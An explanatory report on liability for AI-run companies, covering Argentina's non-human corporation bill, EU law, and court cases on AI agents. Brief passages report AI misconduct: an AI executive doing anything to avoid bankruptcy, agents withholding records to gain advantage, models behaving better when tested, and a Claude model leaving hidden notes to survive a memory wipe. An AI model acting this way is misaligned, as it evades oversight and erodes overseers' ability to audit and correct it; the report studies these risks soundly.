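The wholesaler can use a register to find out which company bought the ovens. But if that company owes $9,000 and has $500 in its account, the wholesaler will be $8,500 short, and limited liability means the owners don't have to make up the difference. A careful wholesaler could have asked for payment in advance, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-run delivery van has no chance to negotiate with the company beforehand.

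In 2026 Argentina's government proposed giving limited liability to companies with no human managers and possibly no human owners. Much of the dispute that followed was about who would pay for harm these companies caused.

### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May to replace Argentina's 1972 companies law. The bill would create two new kinds of company, which press reports have sometimes confused. The first is the automated company, which could operate entirely through algorithms or AI systems, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). The second is a legal form for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold digital tokens and whose rules run as software on a blockchain.

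Milei presented the plan in the *Financial Times* on 4 June. AI agents or robots would run the "non-human corporation", and human shareholders would be optional. Milei called limited liability "a precondition for their existence" because software that makes its own decisions in unpredictable surroundings will sometimes cause losses (quoted in The Irish Times, *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought*, 2026). Shareholders could choose which governance law applied to their company but would have to disclose its ultimate owners (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026).

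Milei also cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a California case. Hackers had stolen about $55 million from a trading platform run by a DAO, and customers sued people who held the DAO's tokens. In 2023 a federal judge let the case continue because the DAO could be a general partnership, in which every partner is personally liable for its debts. An investor might see the ruling as a reason to create a new legal form, while the customers might prefer the existing law because it let them sue the token holders.

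The bill required more of humans than Milei's article did, at least for DAOs. Their managers had to be human and listed in the public register. A DAO would pay from its own assets for harm it caused, including harm from software faults. Managers would pay personally for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their position, or breaches of the law or the company's rules or instructions.

The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) adds that the draft required a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules applied. The draft also required a promoter, the person who sets up the DAO, to accept unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. But this liability ended once the DAO was registered, so it would not help anyone the DAO injured after that.

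*El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (iProfesional, 2026) reports that the draft bill let AI make management decisions in automated companies without specifying that a human had to be responsible. Legal commentators cited by The Next Web noted that a director who configured or supervised an AI system would still answer for what it did. That protects victims only if the company has such a director. According to Diario Judicial (2026), an Argentine legal news service, the bill's most delicate legal question was how to attribute and prove intent and responsibility in a business without human operators.

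### Harari's objection and Milei's answer

Harari replied in the *Financial Times* on 8 June, in an article that La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that human executives want their company to succeed but care even more about staying out of prison. He argued that an AI chief executive would have only the company to care about, and would presumably do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI would be the equivalent of death. Harari also feared that AI companies would use their legal status to gain access to politics, for example through campaign donations.

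Milei had praised the Dutch East India Company as the pioneer of limited liability. Harari answered that people in the port of Jayakarta, in what is now Indonesia, felt the consequences more sharply than people in Amsterdam. The company burned Jayakarta in 1619 and replaced it with Batavia, the capital of its Asian empire. Harari wrote that Milei hoped to make Buenos Aires a new Amsterdam but risked making it a new Batavia.

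On 18 June, Milei published a reply, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), which attributes the Dutch company's abuses to the military and diplomatic powers in its state charter. An Argentine AI company would have no such powers, and a court could seize its assets or dissolve it. This answers the comparison with Batavia well but not the worry about donations, since a company can influence politics without military power.

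Milei also saw a contradiction in Harari's account of punishment. If an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, then the threat of bankruptcy should deter it and make it more careful than an executive who risks only prison. Both could be right, at different points in a company's life. A company with plenty of money and few debts has a lot to lose from a lawsuit. Suppose instead that it has $100,000 left, owes $300,000 next month, and will fail if it does nothing. Its best hope of survival is then a scheme with a one-in-ten chance of raising the money, even if there is a nine-in-ten chance that the scheme costs other people $5 million. Human directors face the same temptation, but a court can jail them or ban them from running companies.

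Milei thought AI firms would probably avoid risk more than humans do. The little evidence there is suggests that this would depend on the model. The Irish Times describes simulated societies of ten agents each, which Emergence AI ran for fifteen days. The Claude agents built a fairly stable democracy without crime. The ChatGPT agents committed no crimes either, but all of them died within ten days, and the Grok society ended in a crime wave and collapse. Agents in a simulation have no real creditors, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in business.

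Milei's better argument was that someone cheated by an AI is better off with a company whose assets they can claim against than with no protection at all. That is true if nobody else is responsible. But if a known person runs the agent without a company, the victim may be able to claim against everything that person owns. Turning the agent into a limited company would then reduce what the victim could collect.

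### The government changes course

The Senate's committee began its hearings on 24 June. Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the agency that supervises companies, said the reform would leave the rules on civil and criminal liability unchanged (Senado de la Nación, *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*). Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, saw no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026).

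Outside lawyers disagreed at a second hearing on 11 August, summarised in Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*. Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, said the bill would only limit business owners' liability until they were liable for nothing. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, said founders were already leaving for places such as Delaware and Argentina needed these rules to keep them.

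On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person or organisation after all. She wanted "concrete, physical, human" control, so that someone would still be responsible if one of these companies caused a disaster. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also reported this requirement as the main change to the bill. The final wording had not been settled, and iProfesional expected no vote in the full Senate before the second week of September. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de modernización societaria, jurisdicción ágil y responsabilidad humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title.

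Bullrich suggested that the management body include at least one *persona jurídica*, the Spanish term for a legal entity such as a company, with the skill to control automated systems. If the wording allows that entity to be an automated company with almost no money, a victim might trace responsibility from one company to another without finding any that can pay. To prevent this, responsibility would have to end with a human being or an organisation that humans manage. Even then, the responsible person might have only a house and some savings to cover $10 million of damage.

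### Ten companies instead of one

Milei expects AI to make it easier to start a business and so to produce many small firms, and counts this as a safeguard against concentrated power. But it may be a problem for people with claims against those firms. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) presents a model that Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank uses to examine when limited liability for AI entities would still give people a reason to take enough care. Zucca's first concern is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many entities with little money in each.

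In a hypothetical example, an AI business has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. If the owner runs it through one company with $1 million of capital, the owner can lose at most $1 million and expects to lose $10,000 a year. Victims bear the other $90,000 of expected harm. If the owner instead splits the $1 million equally among ten companies, and the loss falls on only one of them, the owner can lose at most $100,000 and expects to lose $1,000 a year. Victims then bear $99,000 of the expected harm.

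Splitting the company also changes how the owner behaves. Suppose a test costing $3,000 a year would halve the chance of the loss. The test is worth running because it would prevent $50,000 of expected harm. An owner with one company would pay for it, since it cuts their own expected loss by $5,000, but an owner with ten would save only $500 and would skip it.

Zucca finds that an owner can keep most of the protection without splitting the business as finely as possible, even if each entity holds a few units of activity. In the illustration, five companies with $200,000 each would already cut the owner's expected loss to $2,000.

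Human owners have also limited their liability by dividing a business among many companies. William Carlton, a New York taxi owner, allegedly held twenty cabs through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. One of the cabs badly injured a pedestrian, John Walkovszky, who sued Carlton personally. New York's highest court held in 1966 that dividing a business in this way was not by itself a reason to make the owner pay, and that the legislature could raise the insurance minimum if it was too low. Carlton had to buy cabs and find drivers, which limited how many companies were worth having, whereas the owner of an AI business might need only a filing fee and another copy of the software to add a company.

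### One defect, a thousand claims

Zucca's second concern is that many AI entities will run on the same model, so a single defect could make all of them cause harm at once. Insurers can cover taxi accidents cheaply because those accidents mostly happen independently of each other.

Suppose a thousand AI companies each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $10 million loss. An insurer that covers them all should expect ten losses a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than twenty in a year is below 1 in 500, so an insurer with $200 million can nearly always pay. If instead one shared defect causes all the losses, the insurer will usually have no claims, but in one year in a hundred it will have a thousand. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the claims in the bad year total $10 billion, and the insurer's $200 million would cover 2% of them.

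The companies that use the model can do little about such a defect. The model's developer can do more, but Zucca argues that developers bear only a small fraction of the harm under present law. Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a bank bundles its loans and sells them to investors. The bank chose the borrowers, but the investors lose money if the borrowers default. Regulators therefore make the bank keep at least 5% of the risk. In the AI case, the companies' small capital covers the first losses and the victims bear most of the rest. Unlike investors, the victims cannot charge for taking on this risk.

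If each of the thousand companies has $100,000, together they can pay $100 million of the $10 billion, leaving $9.9 billion unpaid. With a 1% chance of the shared failure each year, the expected unpaid harm is $99 million a year. If preventing the failure costs $20 million a year, a developer would spend that if it had to cover all the unpaid harm, but not if it had to cover only 5%, an expected cost of about $5 million a year. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all the losses that its customers cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it should bear the full harm its defects cause.

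A third difficulty is that the rules on how much capital a firm must hold may not reward prevention. European insurers must hold enough to survive all but the worst year in two hundred, a 99.5% standard. A shared failure with a 0.4% annual chance is rarer than that, so such a rule might require no capital for it. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would prevent $30 million of expected harm a year in the illustration but would not change the firm's required capital. Zucca therefore wants regulators to judge capital rules by whether they reward prevention, as well as by whether firms stay solvent.

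How much these results matter depends on how often companies share defects and how large the losses are, and there is little experience with either. The point about splitting needs less evidence, because it follows from how limited liability works and owners have split companies before.

### Comparing the remedies

The table shows the results of applying several remedies to the ten companies in the first illustration, assuming that the owner has $4 million of other assets and that the insurer and the developer can pay.

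| Remedy | Victims receive from a $10 million loss | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | Owner: $1,000 |
| $1 million minimum capital in each company | $1 million | Owner: $10,000 |
| All ten companies share liability | $1 million | Owner: $10,000 |
| Owner liable beyond the original stake | $5 million | Owner: $50,000 |
| Compulsory insurance for $10 million | $10 million | Owner: about $100,000 in premiums, plus the insurer's costs |
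| Developer pays what the company cannot | $10 million | Owner: $1,000; developer: $99,000 |

A minimum capital requirement is easy to check, but the amount has to match the harm a company can do. Germany requires €25,000 to form a standard private company, enough to cover 0.25% of a €10 million loss. If the minimum were $10 million, the owner of ten companies would need $100 million, and small businesses could not afford to form even one.

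Zucca would instead treat entities under common control as one for liability purposes. This removes the advantage of splitting a company but leaves the owner no more exposed than with a single company. It also requires a reliable record of who controls each entity, which the A-corp's register of owners would supply. A company with no owners would be connected to its sister companies only by the AI that runs them all.

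Making owners liable for more than their stake would give them a stronger reason to prevent harm. In 1991, Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should owe accident victims a proportionate share of whatever the company could not pay, while limited liability would still apply to ordinary lenders' claims. This distinction makes sense because lenders can charge for the risk. Britain's Limited Liability Act 1855 required companies to put "limited" in their names to warn creditors, but that warning doesn't help a pedestrian whom a company injures. Unlimited liability also compensates victims only if the owners have money, as the City of Glasgow Bank's collapse showed, and it does nothing if the law allows a company to have no human shareholders and it has none.

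Compulsory insurance compensates victims even when a company's owners could not afford to. It encourages care only if insurers can identify careless companies and charge them more. Car insurers can use decades of accident records to do this, but no such records exist for a new AI model. Some insurers may refuse to offer cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. If no insurer will offer cover, a law requiring it would in effect ban AI-run companies.

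The American rules on nuclear accidents deal with losses too large for one insurer. Each reactor's operator buys insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the operators of all the reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. This works because an accident at one plant leaves the others in business. A defect in a shared AI model could ruin all the contributors at once, so a similar fund for AI would have to collect some of its money in advance and include firms that use different models.

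Developer liability is the only remedy in the table that puts the cost of a shared defect on the firm best able to prevent it. But a developer is also a limited company. If it had $1 billion, it would expect to lose at most $10 million a year from a 1% chance of the $10 billion failure, so it still would not spend $20 million on prevention. Zucca would therefore require developers to hold capital against such claims. Developers also cannot control how every customer uses a model, and one that releases a model for free might have no income to pay claims. Zucca would combine developer liability with shared liability across an owner's entities, which gives the owner a reason to be careful too.

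### What the European Union tried

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution, best known for the phrase "electronic persons", dealt mostly with compensation. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers, owners or users who paid into such a fund. The list also included a public register linking each robot to its fund and, as the last item, electronic personhood.

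Experts who signed a 2018 open letter against the idea thought that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that company law was a poor model, because companies have humans who represent and direct them. Bullrich's amendment would partly meet the second objection. A group that advised the Commission concluded in 2019 that courts could assign liability without creating a new legal person. The group noted that an electronic person would need its own funds, which would in practice cap what victims could recover.

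By October 2020, the European Parliament had changed its mind. It proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems should carry insurance and pay for harm whether or not they were at fault, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. The European Commission's weaker AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would still have required victims to show that someone was at fault. But it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault caused the harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

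EU member states must put the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date. Software, including AI, now counts as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. The developer also remains responsible for defects that appear later through updates or continued learning, as long as the product is still under its control. If the technology is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court may presume it. Developers cannot avoid these duties through their terms of service.

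This gives the injured pedestrian something close to the developer liability that Zucca recommends. It doesn't help the wholesaler, because only human beings can claim under the directive, and it covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data but not purely financial loss. Suppliers ruined by an AI company would have to rely on contract law and national rules on fault.

The directive also doesn't require developers to hold capital or insurance. By default, it lets them escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. A developer might use the defence when a widely used model has a rare flaw.

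Novelli and colleagues observe that EU law generally resists giving AI systems legal personhood. Most of these measures are compatible with that, since they make a developer or an operator pay.

### Companies without members

An AI may be able to control a company without any new statute. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described the method in articles from 2014 onwards. A human founder forms a limited liability company, a flexible American type of business whose owners are called members. The founder signs an operating agreement requiring the company to do whatever a particular software program decides, and then withdraws. The company still exists and can own property, but it has no members, and the software controls it.

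Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argues that a founder can avoid this rule by overriding it in the operating agreement or by setting up two companies that own each other. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept either method. State bans on AI personhood might not prevent these arrangements, because the legal person would be the company, not the software.

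In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) recounts the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's warning that AI-run companies would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes, and would weaken democratic control. Brensing thinks later laws requiring companies to disclose their real owners have partly addressed this concern. That protection has since shrunk in the United States, where the Treasury exempted domestic companies from its disclosure rule in March 2025. European law is often stricter about who may manage a company. For example, the managing director of a German private company must be a human being.

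Wyoming went further in 2021 with a statute that lets a DAO register as a limited liability company managed by its members or by an algorithm. The company must have a registered agent in the state to receive legal papers. Its filing must identify the software that governs it, and it must be possible to change that software. Members of a registered DAO get the limited liability that the token holders in *Sarcuni* lacked.

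The Wyoming law has had some practical use. In July 2021, American CryptoFed became the first DAO to register under the law, and that autumn it tried to register two digital tokens with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission moved to block this in November, saying the company's filing was incomplete and misleading. So a regulator could find a registered DAO and act against it. But humans had founded the organisation and prepared its filings, so the case is weak evidence about a company that an AI runs by itself.

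Brensing proposes that each AI system act through an operating company with a defined purpose, owned by a holding company under human control. The holding company would bear ultimate responsibility and could shut the arrangement down. Brensing also describes a similar American design by Okuno and Okuno (2025), in which one company administers the AI model and each use of it has its own assets and liabilities. This separation would help creditors see which assets support which activity, but it would also make the splitting that worries Zucca routine.

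A pilot of Brensing's design with EU limited companies is still in development. Registering the companies would test little, since ordinary companies already own subsidiaries. A case in which an operating company could not pay a claim would be more informative. Limited liability also protects parent companies, so unless the holding company had signed a guarantee, a supplier owed €9,000 might collect no more from this structure than from an AI company with no humans in it.

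## Courts: hearing disputes that involve AI agents

Rules about who pays help the wholesaler only once a court applies them. If the wholesaler sues the café for $9,000, the judge will find few decided cases about AI agents and will have to draw on cases about websites, chatbots and trading software.

### Getting the claim into court

A court needs jurisdiction, meaning authority over the parties and the subject of the dispute. That is easy to show if the café is in the same state. But the agent may have ticked a box accepting the wholesaler's terms, which may require every dispute to go to a private arbitrator elsewhere. Whether the arbitration clause binds the café depends on whether the agent had authority to accept it. American courts usually decide for themselves whether a party agreed to arbitrate at all, so a court might have to rule on the agent's authority before the dispute about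 the ovens can be heard.

The wholesaler must then serve papers on the defendant, which is harder when nobody knows who runs the software. In 2022 an American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, sued Ooki DAO, the successor to the organisation in the *Sarcuni* case. Ooki DAO had no office, so the regulator submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. A federal judge accepted this, partly because members had discussed the lawsuit in the forum. The method wouldn't work for an agent that has stopped running and never had a website, which is a good reason for registers to require an address for legal papers.

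Nobody appeared for Ooki DAO, so in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment that imposed a $643,542 penalty, permanently banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

Companies can appear in American federal courts only through a lawyer. If an AI entity could sue, it would presumably need one too, and the lawyer would have to know which copy of the AI could give instructions or accept a settlement. Judges may also object to AI speakers in court. In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in a New York appeal, played a video of an AI-generated man presenting the argument, and a judge stopped it within seconds.

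### Whose act was it?

Once the parties are in court, the judge must decide who placed the order. The closest American appeals court ruling, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), concerns access to an online store. Amazon wanted to keep out Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose optional AI assistant can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store. Amazon could have blocked Comet's assistant if it had identified itself in the data a browser sends to a website, but it did not.

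Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 the trial judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that order and then cancelled it on 4 August.

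The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The appeals court held that the assistant is a tool and not a person, so either Perplexity or the user had to be the one accessing Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a federal crime.

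This reasoning depends heavily on where the software runs. A court might decide differently if an agent browsed from its developer's own servers. The Ninth Circuit left open what would happen if Perplexity had more control over the assistant. It also declined to say whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). In the latest reported step, on 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had begun to block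 Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

The August ruling expressly allows Amazon to regulate access through its terms for users. It may therefore have protected Perplexity but left Perplexity's customers exposed, because if the user is the one accessing the store, the user is responsible for any breach of those terms. Amazon would probably close a shopper's account before it sued, and the shopper would then have to decide whether getting the account back was worth a lawsuit.

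The ruling helps the wholesaler somewhat because it treats the agent's conduct as the user's. But allowing software into a shop is different from agreeing to buy ovens, and the ruling does not decide whether a user is bound by an agent's purchase. The judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

A business is less able to deny responsibility for its own software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot said that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the answer linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests made after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution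 Tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. Contract law is more developed. Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law under which programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed its terms. The law lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with somebody else's program, but the café owner made no such mistake, because the owner's own program bought the ovens.

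The United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024. It covers both AI and simpler software, including deals between two machines, according to the UN Information Service (2024). Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Nobody can avoid this attribution just because the outcome was unexpected.

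Under Article 8, however, the other side cannot rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A café's order for two ovens looks ordinary, so the wholesaler would probably win. If the agent had ordered two hundred, the wholesaler should have telephoned the café to check.

The Model Law has no force until a legislature enacts it, and it leaves the consequences of attribution to other law. Businesses could write similar rules into their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. The institute adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025.

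### When the price is absurd

Programs sometimes accept terms that no sensible person would. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal examined in detail whether such a contract stands.

B2C2 used a computer program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, which left its own exchange with almost no orders. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. The seller was B2C2, whose director, Maxime Boonen, had set its program to charge 10 bitcoin per ether when the market was empty. The normal rate was about 0.04. In thirteen trades the customers paid 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine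 reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

A contract can fail if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a basic term. Neither company knew that the trades were happening, so the majority examined the programmer's state of mind, from the writing of the program up to the moment of the contract. They asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and meaning to take advantage. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. The court upheld the contracts and found that Quoine had broken its agreement by cancelling them. A programmer who learned of an error later and let the program run in order to profit from it would have had a weaker case.

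The majority tied this test to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. A language model can respond differently to the same instruction. Its developer wrote no rule about ovens, and the café owner typed only three words, so a judge would not find the reason for the order in either person's mind. UNCITRAL notes in a working paper that it may be hard to trace an AI system's output to any party's will.

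Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the prices. That test suits AI agents better, because it can be applied even if no programmer foresaw the transaction. Article 8 of the Model Law takes a similar approach.

### What the logs can prove

The best evidence of what happened is probably the agent's log. American courts can admit such records fairly easily, because the rule against hearsay, which keeps out many statements made outside court, covers only statements by people. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed at a set of coordinates on a satellite image was not hearsay, because a program had placed it. The party offering such evidence must still show that the machine is reliable. In August 2025 a federal rules committee published a draft rule that would hold some machine-generated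 evidence to the standard for expert witnesses.

Getting the log is often harder. In the café case, the developer may have it but is not yet a party. The wholesaler could subpoena it, but the legal fees might use up much of the $9,000. In *Moffatt*, the main evidence was a screenshot, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The airline also offered no evidence of the correct fare, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure, on the principle that a party who withholds evidence without a good explanation probably expects it to hurt their case. Courts could apply that principle to developers and users who fail to produce logs.

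The agent may not have kept a full record. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents might choose not to store new information if ignorance gave them an advantage. A court can punish a company for shredding documents after a dispute begins, but it would be hard to show that an agent had decided months earlier not to store information. An audit trail outside the agent's control would help.

An expert could also rerun the agent with the same instruction, say a hundred times. If it ordered ovens in three of those runs, the judge would know roughly how often the error occurs, but not why it happened in this case. The test is possible only if the developer has kept the same version of the model.

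### How careful is careful enough?

Contract claims usually don't depend on fault. But if the agent exceeded its authority, the wholesaler may have to argue that the café or the developer was negligent, and many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. The claim in *Moffatt* succeeded because the law recognises negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless statements that a customer reasonably relies on.

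The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It didn't ask how often the chatbot was wrong, and it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. That reasoning was enough to decide a case in which the airline had published two conflicting answers, but a court will also need to consider the error rate when an agent does thousands of jobs well and one badly.

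A judge would need something to compare the agent with. Suppose human purchasing clerks make a serious error in one order out of 100, the café's agent in one out of 300, and the best agents on the market in one out of 1,000. The café was then more careful than an employer with a human clerk, but less careful than it could have been. Ayres and Balkin argue that using an AI should not lighten anyone's duty, which makes the clerk the minimum standard but doesn't settle how quickly a small business must move to a safer agent. Courts can develop an answer over many cases, but only if somebody measures the error rates.

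### Can a court sanction an AI?

If the café loses, it pays or an officer seizes its ovens, as in other cases. Regulators have also acted against software by ordering its owners to delete it or stop using it. In 2021, a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. Both companies had managers who could expect penalties if they ignored the orders.

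If an AI runs a company without such managers, a sanction can still compensate a victim or stop harmful conduct, whatever the AI wants. But it deters the AI only if it interferes with something the AI is trying to achieve.

| Sanction | Effect whatever the AI's goals are | What deterrence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Pays the victim, if the court can find money | The AI needs money and will still need it when judgment comes |
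| Seizure of assets | Secures payment and may halt the activity | The AI cannot easily replace what it loses |
| Loss of a licence | Keeps the AI out of a market, if customers check | The AI's goal depends on lawful access to that market |
| Suspension | Stops the copies that officials can find | The AI's goal suffers from delay, and no other copy can pursue it |

An agent that wanted to run a hospital pharmacy would have a strong reason to keep its licence, but one that wanted only computing power could look for it elsewhere.

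Judges will seldom know which of these agents they are dealing with. Hadfield and Koh report that some experiments find language models choosing as if they had consistent preferences, while more recent work has questioned whether those preferences are stable. An agent might even change its own preferences to help it achieve its present goal, or its operator might reprogram it. In either case, the court could penalize an agent by taking away something it no longer wants.

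A court may not be able to rely on resetting an agent's memory either. Hadfield and Koh describe a safety test in which a Claude model, expecting its memory to be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself.

For now, courts should choose sanctions based on how well they help victims and protect the public, and treat any deterrent effect on the AI as an added benefit. Seizing an AI's money and suspending the AI fit best because both can be done without knowing its goals. Officials must still find the money and the AI's copies, and an AI with interests of its own might also be entitled to a hearing. When a person profits from the AI, penalizing that person is a more reliable deterrent.

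### Cheaper claims and crowded courts

Moffatt had no lawyer. The tribunal charged C$125, decided the case from documents and ordered Air Canada to reimburse the fee. The decision still came fifteen months after Moffatt first asked for a refund. The wholesaler could not use the same procedure, because the tribunal only hears small claims up to C$5,000.

The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help or not enough help for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. An AI system that can explain a form and draft a claim could be very useful to them.

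AI-assisted filings can also waste a court's time. In June 2025 the High Court in London examined an £89 million claim against a bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had researched them with AI tools, and the solicitor had not checked them. By October 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had documented about 490 court filings with AI-invented material. That count is a poor measure of how many filings people write with AI, because it covers only errors that somebody caught, and a careful AI-written claim is hard to tell from any other.

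The larger burden may come from competently drafted claims. A small-claims court that hears 6,000 cases a year at twenty minutes each needs 2,000 hours of judges' time. If cheap drafting brings in 3,000 more cases, the court needs another 1,000 hours, or everyone waits longer. Some of the new claims will be valid ones that people could not afford to bring before, so raising fees to limit the number of cases would turn away the people who had just gained access.

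A business such as a debt collector could use an AI agent to file thousands more lawsuits. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in 2020 that, where data existed, more than 70% of American debt-collection suits ended in default judgments, usually because the defendant never responded. Courts could charge bulk filers more than individuals, and refuse a default judgment until the claimant proved that the debt was owed and that the defendant had been properly notified of the suit. In a dispute over an agent's purchase, that proof should include the agent's log.

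### An arbitrator that drafts its own award

One response to a shortage of judges is to automate some of the judging. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. Developers trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. It summarises each side's case, lets the parties correct the summary, then analyses the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it and signs the final version.

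The association promoted the service as faster and cheaper. Human review is valuable only if the reviewer reconsiders the case, so a stronger test would be how often the reviewers changed the result, and whether they changed it as often at the end of a long day as at the beginning. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings issued under their names because the rulings contained serious errors. Both later explained that someone on their staff had used AI in drafting.

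Construction disputes are a sensible place to start because the parties are usually businesses, the records are extensive and most of the arguments are about money. But American courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's award for an ordinary mistake of fact or law, so an error in a draft, such as a misread invoice, would probably stand if the human reviewer missed it.

### Fast tribunals or human judges?

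The case for automated tribunals is strongest where the alternative is no hearing. Nobody will pay a judge to decide ten thousand disputes over $40 orders, but software could decide them in an afternoon. Online marketplaces already work this way. eBay's system reportedly handled about 60 million disputes a year, most without a human decision-maker. Agents that trade within seconds would also benefit from getting a ruling before a thousand more trades depend on the disputed one.

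Speed is less attractive when the software repeats the same error. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated calculation, known as Robodebt, to demand repayment from people on welfare. The method was unlawful, and the government used it to claim at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

A right to a human appeal would catch some errors. If an automated tribunal got 10% of 10,000 cases wrong and 60% of the people it wronged appealed successfully, 400 wrong decisions would remain. If only 10% did, 900 would remain. A human judge who erred in 5% of the same cases would leave 500. The automated tribunal's accuracy would therefore depend on whether people understood the decision and had time to challenge it, and many Robodebt recipients did not.

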